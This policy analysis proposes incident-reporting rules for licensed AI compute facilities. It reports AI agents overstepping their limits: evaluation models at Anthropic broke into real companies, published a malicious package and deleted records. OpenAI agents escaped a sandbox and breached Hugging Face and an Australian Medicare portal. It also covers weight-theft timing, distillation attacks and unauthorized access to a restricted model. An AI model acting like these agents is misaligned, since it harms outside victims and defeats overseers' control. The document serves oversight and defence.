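A group of financial industry associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argue that the rule forces companies to disclose too early, which gives investors less useful information and invites class actions over incomplete notices. They say older disclosure rules and notices under Item 8.01 would still protect investors. They want the SEC to narrow the definition of an incident if it keeps the rule. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters from the National Association of Manufacturers, a bank holding company and a group of consumer and privacy organizations.

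The rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to Mondaq, but the SEC has become less aggressive about cyber disclosure. In November 2025 it dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds over the company's statements about its security.

More changes may follow. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, which sets much of what companies must disclose in their regular reports, including how they manage cyber risk. The SEC expects to finish several of its disclosure reforms in early 2027. Industry groups want any relief to cover foreign companies too, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks the SEC to make matching changes to the forms those companies use to report incidents and cyber risk.

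The SEC doesn't seem about to repeal Item 1.05. The National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists executive pay and shareholder proposals among the expected topics of the SEC's next proposals. SEC Chair Paul Atkins also wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, and Item 1.05 already depends on materiality.

### Does telling victims reduce harm?

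There is better evidence on an older kind of disclosure law, which requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. Because states acted in different years, researchers could compare states with a law to states without one yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. In simplified form, their model was:

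identity theft = state effect + time effect + *d* × law + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the time effect removes changes that happened everywhere at once. The variable *law* is 1 once a state has a disclosure law and 0 before that, so *d* measures the change that came with the law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known identity thefts, so this would reduce overall identity theft by about 2 percent.

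The estimate is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, because people who get a breach notice may be more likely to detect and report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit. And companies with customers in several states may have notified all their affected customers, which would make states with and without a law look more alike than they were.

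Later studies are consistent with this. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covered 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) looked at companies instead of victims. It found that after states passed these laws, companies did more to reduce their cyber risk, and investors treated their shares as less risky.

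Only some of this applies to model weights. People who learn that their Social Security numbers were stolen can freeze their credit, but the public can do almost nothing to protect itself from a stolen model. The identity theft studies don't separate the benefit of such precautions from the benefit of any improvement in companies' security. Ashraf and Sunder's result is more relevant to AI facilities because it suggests that the prospect of a public notice makes companies spend more on protection.

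### Would publicity make AI facilities safer?

The argument for public disclosure is that it informs people who can put pressure on an operator. The SEC notes that managers may hide an attack to protect the share price. It expects some companies to invest more in security because they anticipate how investors will react. AI developers could also use public notices to choose where to train their models. Investors and developers would not get this information from a confidential report to a licensing authority.

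But investors care about future profits, which might barely fall if a foreign intelligence service used a stolen model in secret. A share price drop of less than 1 percent is also a weak punishment for a breach that could affect national security.

The rule does not cover private companies unless they have sold securities, such as registered bonds, that bring them under SEC reporting rules. It covers roughly 7,300 US companies and 1,200 foreign ones, though the foreign companies need only repeat what they have already made public elsewhere. OpenAI was private in 2023, so it would not have had to disclose that year's breach even if the rule had been in force. A facility license could cover every operator regardless of who owned it.

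An early notice can also help attackers. Companies told the SEC that it could tip off an intruder who was still inside, or lead others to exploit the same flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* advises security teams to prepare for escalated or copycat attacks after a notice.

An intruder who copies a terabyte of weights at ten megabits per second to avoid detection would have about 430 gigabytes after four days. If he then learns from a public notice that the operator knows about the breach, he no longer has a reason to go slowly, and he could copy the rest in about 75 minutes at one gigabit per second. The operator should have cut him off by then, but the rule requires it to publish the notice even if it hasn't.

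The SEC accepts some risk of tipping off attackers because investors need timely information. It also cites research that found no sign that more specific cyber disclosures lead to more attacks. That research is only slightly reassuring here, because it looked at companies' general descriptions of their cyber risks, not at notices about ongoing attacks. For a frontier compute facility, much of the added risk would fall on people who own no shares in the operator.

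The power to delay a notice only partly solves this problem. An agency can recommend a delay, but under its guidelines the Department of Justice expects the company to agree, and the rule permits a delay without requiring one. A company that fears shareholder lawsuits may prefer to publish. If a licensing authority wanted time to warn other facilities, it would need a license condition requiring the operator to seek a delay when told to, and the Attorney General would still have to approve the delay before the four days ran out.

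## Which incidents should a licensed operator have to report?

Securities law lets a company decide which incidents matter enough to announce. A facility license could instead list the events an operator must report, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. The best design is probably to have operators report a short list of events immediately and record everything else in a log that inspectors can read. An event belongs on the short list if the operator would have evidence of it and somebody could act on the report.

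### Attacks on the model

An operator's evidence that model weights were stolen would usually be outgoing traffic and a record of who opened the tenant's storage. If the operator reports the theft, the tenant can identify the stolen files and change its keys, intelligence agencies can look for the copy, and other operators can fix the same vulnerability.

An operator should have to report unauthorized access even without proof of copying, because the traffic records may be incomplete. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers unauthorized access, theft, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission.

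Some attacks would leave no trace in an operator's records. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes side-channel attacks, in which someone learns what a processor is doing by measuring its power use, sound or electromagnetic field. An operator is more likely to find the sensor used for this than to detect the theft itself, so operators should also have to report any unexplained device near the servers.

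An operator can easily detect tampering in saved models and in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. It can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. Tampering is very hard to detect during training, because the weights change at every step and only the tenant knows what its training data should contain.

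A tenant that learns of sabotage can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat the training from that point. Altered firmware matters to more people, because other facilities may run the same machines.

A license could borrow the definition of "unauthorized access" to AI from a Senate amendment on sharing threat information, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The definition covers copying model weights, as well as malicious code, backdoors and manipulated data.

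### Stolen time and missing chips

A chip that nobody has rented should be nearly idle, so an operator can find stolen computing time by comparing its billing records with chip activity. This fails if the thief uses a paying tenant's account and the tenant doesn't notice the extra activity.

How much a theft of computing time matters depends on its size. In the cluster of 100,000 chips from the first section, a thief using 1 percent of the chips would need more than three years at full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations. With 10 percent, he would need about 116 days. Export-control officials could act on a report of the larger theft, but would have little use for a report that an employee ran a private job over the weekend. If an outsider broke in to get computing time, the operator should have to report the break-in, whatever the intruder used the time for.

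An operator can find missing chips by counting, but chips also leave the building for legitimate reasons, such as failure. If 3 percent failed each year (an assumed rate), a facility with 100,000 chips would send out about 58 a week. A dishonest employee could label working chips as broken and sell them. The operator would therefore need to track each chip by serial number from the rack until it reaches the manufacturer or is shredded.

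Customs and export-control officers can stop missing chips only while they are still in the country, so reporting the loss after the annual inventory would be too late. A license could give the operator a few days to recount and require a report if the chips are still missing.

### People, buildings and suppliers

Physical intrusion leaves familiar evidence, such as camera footage and badge records, and the police know what to do with it.

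Insider misconduct is harder to recognize because the insider has permission to be there. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had closely restricted. They guessed the model's web address on launch day and came in through a vendor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor and that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

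The data center's operator would probably not have noticed the breach, since the group's requests looked like ordinary use. A list of reportable incidents limited to the theft of model weights would also miss this case, because there is no sign that the group copied the model it used. A license could cover such cases by requiring the operator to obtain reports from its tenants about unauthorized use of restricted models and pass them on.

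An accusation can ruin an employee who did nothing wrong. Operators should therefore have to report acts, such as opening a file without a work reason or switching off an alarm, but not a manager's suspicions.

It is hard to decide which attacks on suppliers concern the facility. Lee mentions a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers. The hackers reached account and banking data, and Lee says the incident also affected a data center's power and operations. An operator should have to report a compromise of a supplier's products or of the connection the supplier uses for remote maintenance, but not the theft of a supplier's invoices.

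The license should define the facility broadly enough to include its electricity supply, cooling and security systems. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the British bill counts all three as part of a data center service.

### Failed controls

A license would require protections such as logging, cameras and the isolation of dangerous experiments. When a protection fails, the operator has direct evidence of the failure, and the authority can order a repair without knowing whether anyone exploited the gap.

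Small failures happen constantly in a large building, so the nuclear rules require a call only if nobody compensates for the failure in time. The same test would suit a data center, where a guard can stand in for a broken badge reader, for example. A missing barrier between an experiment and the internet is more serious, partly because staff may not know it is missing.

### The Anthropic breaches

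After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real organizations. The models were supposed to find hidden information in a simulated network built by Irregular, an outside testing company. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

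- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
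- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. The company disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

If all these evaluations had run in a licensed facility, the operator could have noticed the third attack in its traffic records, because few legitimate jobs probe 9,000 machines that belong to strangers. Uploading one package to PyPI looks much more like normal work. The best evidence was in the transcripts of the runs, which Anthropic had but an operator normally would not have.

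The operator should have to report all four incidents as attacks on outsiders. If the license required isolation, the operator would also have to report the open connection as a failed control, even if no model had attacked anyone. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review and found the first signs of internet access. The operator's duty to report would have started then if Anthropic had told the operator.

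A separate incident shows why a license needs both items. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Because no isolation had failed, only the item on attacks against outsiders could apply.

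Reports of this kind mostly help the victims. On July 27, Anthropic notified the three organizations from its first review. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30. An authority might have found the right person there sooner.

The item does need limits. Security companies attack their clients' systems with permission, and people rent cloud computers to send spam or scan for weaknesses. An operator with a large general cloud business could have to report such activity constantly. It should report immediately when an attack from the facility gets into someone's systems without permission, or when an AI agent attacks a target its user did not choose. It can stop and log other abuse.

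### Four triggers

For each class of incident, the license must also specify how far an event has to progress before the operator must report it. The trigger could be harm, a defeated protection, a credible attempt or a near miss.

The three state AI laws require harm before a theft of weights becomes reportable. Harm is the worst of these conditions for a data center, because the operator may never learn what the thief did with the weights.

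An operator can check its own systems to see whether someone has defeated a protection. OpenAI's agents would have met this trigger when they left their sandbox, before they touched Hugging Face. They got out through an unknown flaw in JFrog Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Anthropic's models did not have to defeat any protection to get out, because the connection was already open. The only protections they defeated were on the victims' systems, which the operator could not inspect. This trigger therefore works well only if operators must also report failed controls.

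A credible attempt can be worth reporting even when it fails. If an update lets one facility's remote controllers reject malware written for exactly that model, another facility with the same controllers may not have installed the update. "Credible" is open to interpretation, so the license could instead list signs that staff can recognize: the attacker used valid stolen credentials, a previously unknown flaw, or knowledge of the facility that isn't public.

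A near miss can happen without an attacker. For example, a technician might discover that anyone on the internet could have downloaded a saved model at any time in the past week, but that nobody did.

The argument for collecting near misses is that they are much more common than breaches and reveal the same weaknesses. If an attacker must get past three safeguards in turn, and each stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it, then out of 1,000 attempts, one succeeds and nine fail at the last safeguard. If operators reported those nine near misses as well as the breach, the authority would have ten events to learn from instead of one. Real safeguards tend to fail together, for example when one stolen password gets an attacker past several of them, so the true ratio of near misses to breaches is probably lower.

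The UK government has gone furthest in this direction, proposing that data centers report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on the operation or security of their systems. The law firm Gowling WLG reads this as covering serious near misses, which operators would report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to its *Incident reporting*, the government also wants reports of pre-positioning, in which an attacker gains access and waits.

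The wording could still change. The House of Commons considered House of Lords amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). One government amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen, but it depends on later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

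"Could have had" is a loose test, because almost any failure could have been serious if several other things had also gone wrong. An easier test would be whether only luck or a single safeguard prevented a breach. The operator can apply it by listing the safeguards and checking which ones worked.

The best general trigger for a report is probably a defeated protection or an uncovered control failure. Operators should also immediately report credible attempts and near misses that involve weights, firmware or the server hall, and can log the rest.

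### Is distillation a breach?

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But a competitor can collect answers from someone else's model in bulk and train on them to gain some of its abilities without access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

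Using systematic queries to replicate a model's capabilities is arguably a breach, because the victim loses some of what a thief of the weights would take. The Senate amendment supports this view by including such querying in its definition of unauthorized access. In the House, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act calls these incidents "model extraction attacks." The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

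A facility license, though, should usually not require the operator to report this. Nobody has broken into the building, the network or the storage, and the operator has almost no evidence of what happened. If an average answer took up four kilobytes, the 16 million answers would total about 64 gigabytes, far less than the terabytes in a frontier model's weights, and they would leave through the same channel as honest customers' answers. The tenant can see the accounts, payments and questions, and can connect them.

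Data center operators also have little to add to the proposed remedies. The House bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Senators Schiff and Banks followed in July with a bill that would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

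Even supporters of action find it difficult to distinguish attacks from legitimate use. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, wants Congress to narrow the definition of prohibited conduct to protect legitimate research. It also wants federal standards for detecting extraction. Without them, operators would have no agreed test for telling an attack from heavy use.

There are two exceptions. First, a cloud company that sells access to a tenant's model may run the accounts itself, and would then have the evidence. Second, attackers who break into the system that limits how many questions each customer may ask have defeated a protection, so the operator should report the break-in.

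### A thousand reports for ten breaches

The strongest argument for a short list of reportable incidents is that a long one could produce far more false alarms than reports of real breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 20 licensed facilities, each with 50 suspicious events a year, and that 1 event in 100 is a real breach. If operators had to report every suspicious event, the regulator would receive 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 would concern real breaches.

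If operators must report every suspicion, the authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 990 are false alarms. Now suppose that operators first apply a screen that keeps 90 percent of the real breaches and 5 percent of the false alarms:

real breaches reported = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms reported = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

The authority receives about 58 reports and misses one breach. About 15 percent of the reports concern real breaches, up from 1 percent. If each report takes an official two working days, the authority needs about half of one full-time employee to handle them, down from about nine.

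The drawback is that one breach is missed. To catch it, the authority would have to read about 940 more reports, which at the same pace would take one person more than eight years. Catching a theft of a frontier model's weights might justify that much work, but the officials would probably miss it too. After hundreds of false alarms, they would have to recognize it from a report with little detail, when the operator's own staff had already dismissed it.

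A stricter screen soon becomes dangerous because it filters out real breaches. If it kept only half of the real breaches and 1 percent of the false alarms, the authority would get about 15 reports a year and miss five breaches.

The numbers can be much larger than in the example, as Anthropic's search shows, although it counted transcripts rather than suspicious events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again (seven runs in total) and no others of similar severity. No authority could have read even the flagged transcripts, so the company has to do the first screening itself.

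The same search shows why the discarded events need a record. Anthropic's first scan used an AI agent to find the runs with internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. The company found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they led it to the fourth incident. It could correct the mistake only because it still had the transcripts.

### What goes on the list and what goes in the log

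Operators could use the list itself to decide which incidents to report, because its items describe things that staff can observe.

| Class | Report immediately | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access or copying; credible attempts and near misses | Crude attempts that the defenses blocked |
| Tampering | Unexplained change to firmware or a saved model; training data that the tenant says someone altered | Fingerprint mismatch that an update explains |
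| Computing time | Use by an intruder; unauthorized use above a set share of the chips | Small private jobs by staff |
| Physical intrusion | Stranger or unexplained device in the server hall; credible attempts to get in | Lost badge that staff canceled before anyone used it |
| Insiders | Misuse of access to weights, firmware or alarms | Other violations of access rules |
| Chips | Chips still missing after a recount | Counting errors that staff resolved |
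| Suppliers | Backdoor in installed equipment; compromised maintenance connection | Attack on a supplier with no path into the facility |
| Required controls | Failure that nobody covered in time | Failure that staff covered in time |
| Attacks on outsiders | Successful intrusion; AI agent attacking a target its user did not choose | Spam, scans and other abuse that the operator stopped |

A single failed login to a remote controller means little, but if inspectors find the same unusual attempt in the logs of four facilities, someone may be trying to break into each of them in turn. An operator that sees a pattern in its own log should have to report it as it would a listed incident.

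Operators also have to keep the log long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Anthropic found its January incident more than 180 days later, so a company that kept its records only for the 180 days India requires could already have deleted the evidence. The two years in the CIRCIA proposal would be a safer minimum.

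## How fast should reports be made, and to whom?

For events that require immediate reporting, the license must define "immediately" and name who receives the report. The best arrangement is probably a phone call within an hour, a written report within 72 hours and a full account about a month later, all to one authority that must pass them on. When the deadline starts to run can matter more than its length. Where the report is sent also matters. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a breach of an Australian government website to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read the email until the next day.

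### When the clock starts

An operator usually learns about a breach in steps. Suppose a monitoring system flags unusual traffic from a storage server at 9 a.m. on a Monday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, an analyst works out that the server holds a tenant's weights and that nobody authorized the transfer. Three weeks after the alert, a forensic firm confirms that an intruder made a copy. A law could count the reporting deadline from any of these moments.

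| Clock starts at | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| First sign (Monday, 9 a.m.) | 6 hours | Monday, 3 p.m. |
| Reasonable belief (Tuesday, 3 p.m.) | 72 hours | Friday, 3 p.m. |
| Confirmed finding (three weeks after the alert) | 24 hours | 22 days after the alert |

The 24-hour deadline produces a report almost 18 days later than the 72-hour one because it starts at confirmation rather than at reasonable belief. A legislature would get reports almost 20 days sooner by changing the start from confirmation to reasonable belief, but only two days sooner by cutting 72 hours to 24.

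A single bill can use more than one starting point. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, starts its 72-hour clock at reasonable belief, but its 24-hour clock for life-threatening incidents starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word the bill does not define. If a court took "discovers" to mean "confirms", the 24-hour report could be due weeks after the 72-hour one.

Starting the clock at the first sign would overwhelm the authority with false alarms, which made up 990 of the 1,000 suspicious events in the previous section's example. The time of the first sign is also hard to define when a machine raises the alert. If the clock starts when the system records the alert, an operator can miss the deadline before anyone knows about the problem. If it starts when someone reads the alert, an operator can gain time by reading alerts slowly.

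Starting the clock at reasonable belief has a milder form of the same weakness, because an operator can put off drawing the obvious conclusion. The license could instead start the clock when a competent analyst with the operator's data would have formed the belief, whether or not anyone did. Lawyers will argue afterwards about when that was, so a fixed limit would also help. If an alert about weights, firmware or the server hall is still unexplained after 48 hours, the operator could be required to report it as unexplained.

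The license should also specify whose knowledge of a breach starts the reporting period. An analyst may be sure of a theft days before the general counsel hears about it, and the company could claim that it "knew" only when the general counsel did. Counting the knowledge of everyone who works on security, including contractors, would remove most of that delay.

### Copying is faster than reporting

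Even a very fast report will rarely stop a theft of weights. The time needed to copy a file is:

seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

One terabyte therefore takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The same formula shows how fast a thief must copy to finish before a report is due, even if the clock starts with the first stolen byte:

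| Reporting deadline | Speed needed to copy one terabyte first |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8.9 gigabits per second |
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits per second |
| 24 hours | 93 megabits per second |
| 72 hours | 31 megabits per second |

Many home internet connections are faster than 31 megabits per second. The reporting period also starts after copying begins, so the thief has more time than the table suggests. A three-terabyte model takes three times as long to copy, but a connection of 300 megabits per second could still finish before a 24-hour deadline.

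The operator should cut the connection as soon as it suspects a theft, which it can do without help from officials. A report mostly affects who gets to use the stolen copy afterwards and whether the same intruder gets into another facility.

Few recipients can act on a report in the first hour. The tenant can cancel stolen keys and pause a training run that someone may be sabotaging. Police can catch an intruder who is still in the building or stop a van carrying stolen chips. The licensing authority can check whether another facility has just reported the same thing.

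Within a day, a cyber agency can compare the intruder's tools and addresses with earlier attacks and tell the operator where else to look. Investigators can ask the company that rented out the receiving server to preserve its records before it routinely deletes them. If the thief left the weights on that server before moving them abroad, authorities might be able to seize that copy with a court order, though nobody could be sure it was the only one. Within a week, specialists can assess what someone could do with the stolen model, and intelligence agencies can start looking for signs that it is in use.

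Other operators may need a warning in less than a week. Tony Burke, the Australian minister responsible for cybersecurity, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a known vulnerability and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's round number, but an advisory from his department also says that advanced AI is shortening attack timelines from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. If 10 hours is roughly right, an operator that takes its full 72 hours to report leaves other facilities exposed for more than two and a half days after attackers could have started using the flaw.

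### The Medicare portal

The best-documented reporting delay so far involved an AI agent that attacked an outsider. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent running without the safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

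The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It got the server to run commands without an account or password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. This happened on June 18 in universal time, which was early on June 19 in Australia.

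OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10 at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on Tuesday, September 15, and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. They took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

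The portal had stayed open for 88 days after the intrusion. Up to 54 of those passed before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling the victim, and the Australian government had the notice for the last five. A 72-hour deadline running from reasonable belief would have required a report by August 15 at the latest, 26 days before the email. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody knew, or the last five.

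The government was also slow to share the news internally. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19, nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in the month, but according to HeadTopics, the government was not formally told of the breach until a week after they met.

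The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began with an apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. It had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the company deserves some credit for reporting it at all.

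Kwon also said OpenAI's staff chose that inbox because they saw the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened, and that it had just told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. In July, Anthropic notified the victims of its own incidents four days after the first signs, so the need for a careful investigation does not fully explain OpenAI's August delay.

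On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers went further and promised a new regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 but have not said how many hours or days companies would get to notify the government.

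OpenAI has set its own deadlines, but they might not have helped in this case. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published six days after the email to Services Australia, covers public disclosure of model behaviour that developers did not intend. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline. A break-in at a foreign government's server would probably count as complex.

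The framework also made officials in Canberra fear that OpenAI might disclose the Medicare breach publicly before they were ready. A license should require the operator to tell the victim before it tells the public, unless the victim cannot be found in time.

### A call, a report and an account

No single deadline suits both an emergency and an investigation. Nuclear plants handle this by phoning first and writing later, and NIS2 also works in stages. A facility license could set these stages:

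| Stage | Due | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 1 hour after reasonable belief | Which site, what seems to have happened, whether it is still going on, whom to call back |
| First report | 72 hours after reasonable belief | What the operator knows, suspects and does not know; how the intruder got in; which tenant's systems he reached |
| Full account | 30 days after containment | Cause, how staff found the breach, how long that took, repairs |

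The operator should make the one-hour call on a phone line outside the facility's network, because an intruder may be reading the operator's email. The 72-hour deadline matches CIRCIA's, so an operator could prepare both reports together.

Critics object that early reports are often wrong, and recent cases support them. Hugging Face did not know which AI model had attacked it when it announced its breach in July, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports. OpenAI later had to correct its account of the attack because its agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, according to MyJoyOnline.

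Officials can tolerate such errors if they know which statements are guesses. The form could have the operator mark each statement as known or suspected, and the license could exempt honest mistakes from penalties if the operator corrects them promptly. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their reports. Officials should not take steps that are hard to reverse, such as accusing a foreign government, based only on a first call.

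The worry about distraction is more serious. The Substack essay *a harder target*, by geomastery, reports that the Australian government concedes in its own review of its cyber strategy that compliance reporting pulls scarce staff away from responding to incidents. A ten-minute call disrupts the response little if a duty manager makes it, but the calls that come back can disrupt it much more. On the Saturday when news of the Medicare breach spread through the Australian government, the agency's security chief was answering a minister's office and heard from both the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Home Affairs, while his team was still checking what the agent had done. One official should collect all the questions and put them to the operator at set times.

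Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice when fast reporting would interfere with the response, then a thorough report once the incident is over or officials ask for it. They think many events, including the Hugging Face breach, may allow more relaxed timelines. That seems right for the full report but less convincing for the first notice, because an outside victim may not know about the attack, and their system may stay open until someone warns them.

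In the full account, the operator can answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena list about the Hugging Face breach, such as how long the company took to contain the attack and which safeguards it would add before restarting. An operator can't answer these in three days, and requiring it to do so would mostly produce guesses. Arnold and Llerena add that authorities will often learn what to ask only after a serious event, and so also need the power to investigate.

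### Who can use the report?

The first call would naturally go to the licensing authority, which knows the site and can give the operator orders. But the authority may have no one on duty when the call comes. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours, and the 20 facilities in the previous section's example would send about 58 reports a year, or roughly one a week. It would be cheaper for the authority to share the watch center of a cyber agency that already takes such calls every night.

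The cyber agency needs the technical facts the same day because it can see connections that a single operator cannot, and it is used to sharing what it learns. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, or about 12 a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

Police and counterintelligence officers, who investigate foreign spying, need a report within hours if a suspect is on site or evidence is about to disappear. A report to another part of the government may not reach them. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police didn't open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face reported its breach to the police itself. A license should specify who makes the report to these officers, or each agency may assume that another has done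 it. If the suspect is an employee, counterintelligence officers may also want to be told before most of the company is, so that the employee has no chance to destroy evidence.

AI evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can be notified later, once someone has identified the model. If they tested it before release, they may already know how much it could help an attacker with its safeguards removed. They may also recognize an incident as important when a security team does not. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, which was reasonable for an intrusion that apparently exposed no personal data. An evaluator would have been more interested in the fact that an agent with a research task had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to. Yet the AI Safety Institute was brought in late, and partly because a minister's aide expected people to ask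 when it had heard about the breach.

Allied governments usually need only a summary, and the operator should not have to decide which of them get one. But when the victim is abroad, the authority should pass the report on at once. If an American authority had received OpenAI's findings in August, it could have called the Australian Signals Directorate instead of writing to a public inbox. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents, according to Information Age. A government with direct contacts could probably have reached many of them faster.

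The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to file the names of three people officials can contact. A license should require the same of operators, and the authority should give every operator a phone number that someone answers at all hours. Officials also need deadlines. If they had been required to read each notice within an hour and forward it within four, the Australian Signals Directorate would have heard about the Medicare portal on the morning of September 10 instead of late on September 15.

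### Fifty-two duties and one door

A new license would add one more reporting requirement to the many that already exist. In its 2023 report *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Of these, 45 were in effect across 22 agencies and seven were proposed. The number has probably changed since, but the requirements remain largely separate.

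No company owes all 52 reports, but a listed cloud company with Pentagon contracts could owe several after a single breach at an AI facility: one to the licensing authority, one to CISA once its CIRCIA rule is in force, one to the Defense Department and perhaps a public one through the SEC. Each has its own deadline and definition of an incident. The Homeland Security report recommended that agencies adopt a common definition and form, and that they generally require reports within 72 hours of when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The final CIRCIA rule will show how far CISA followed that advice.

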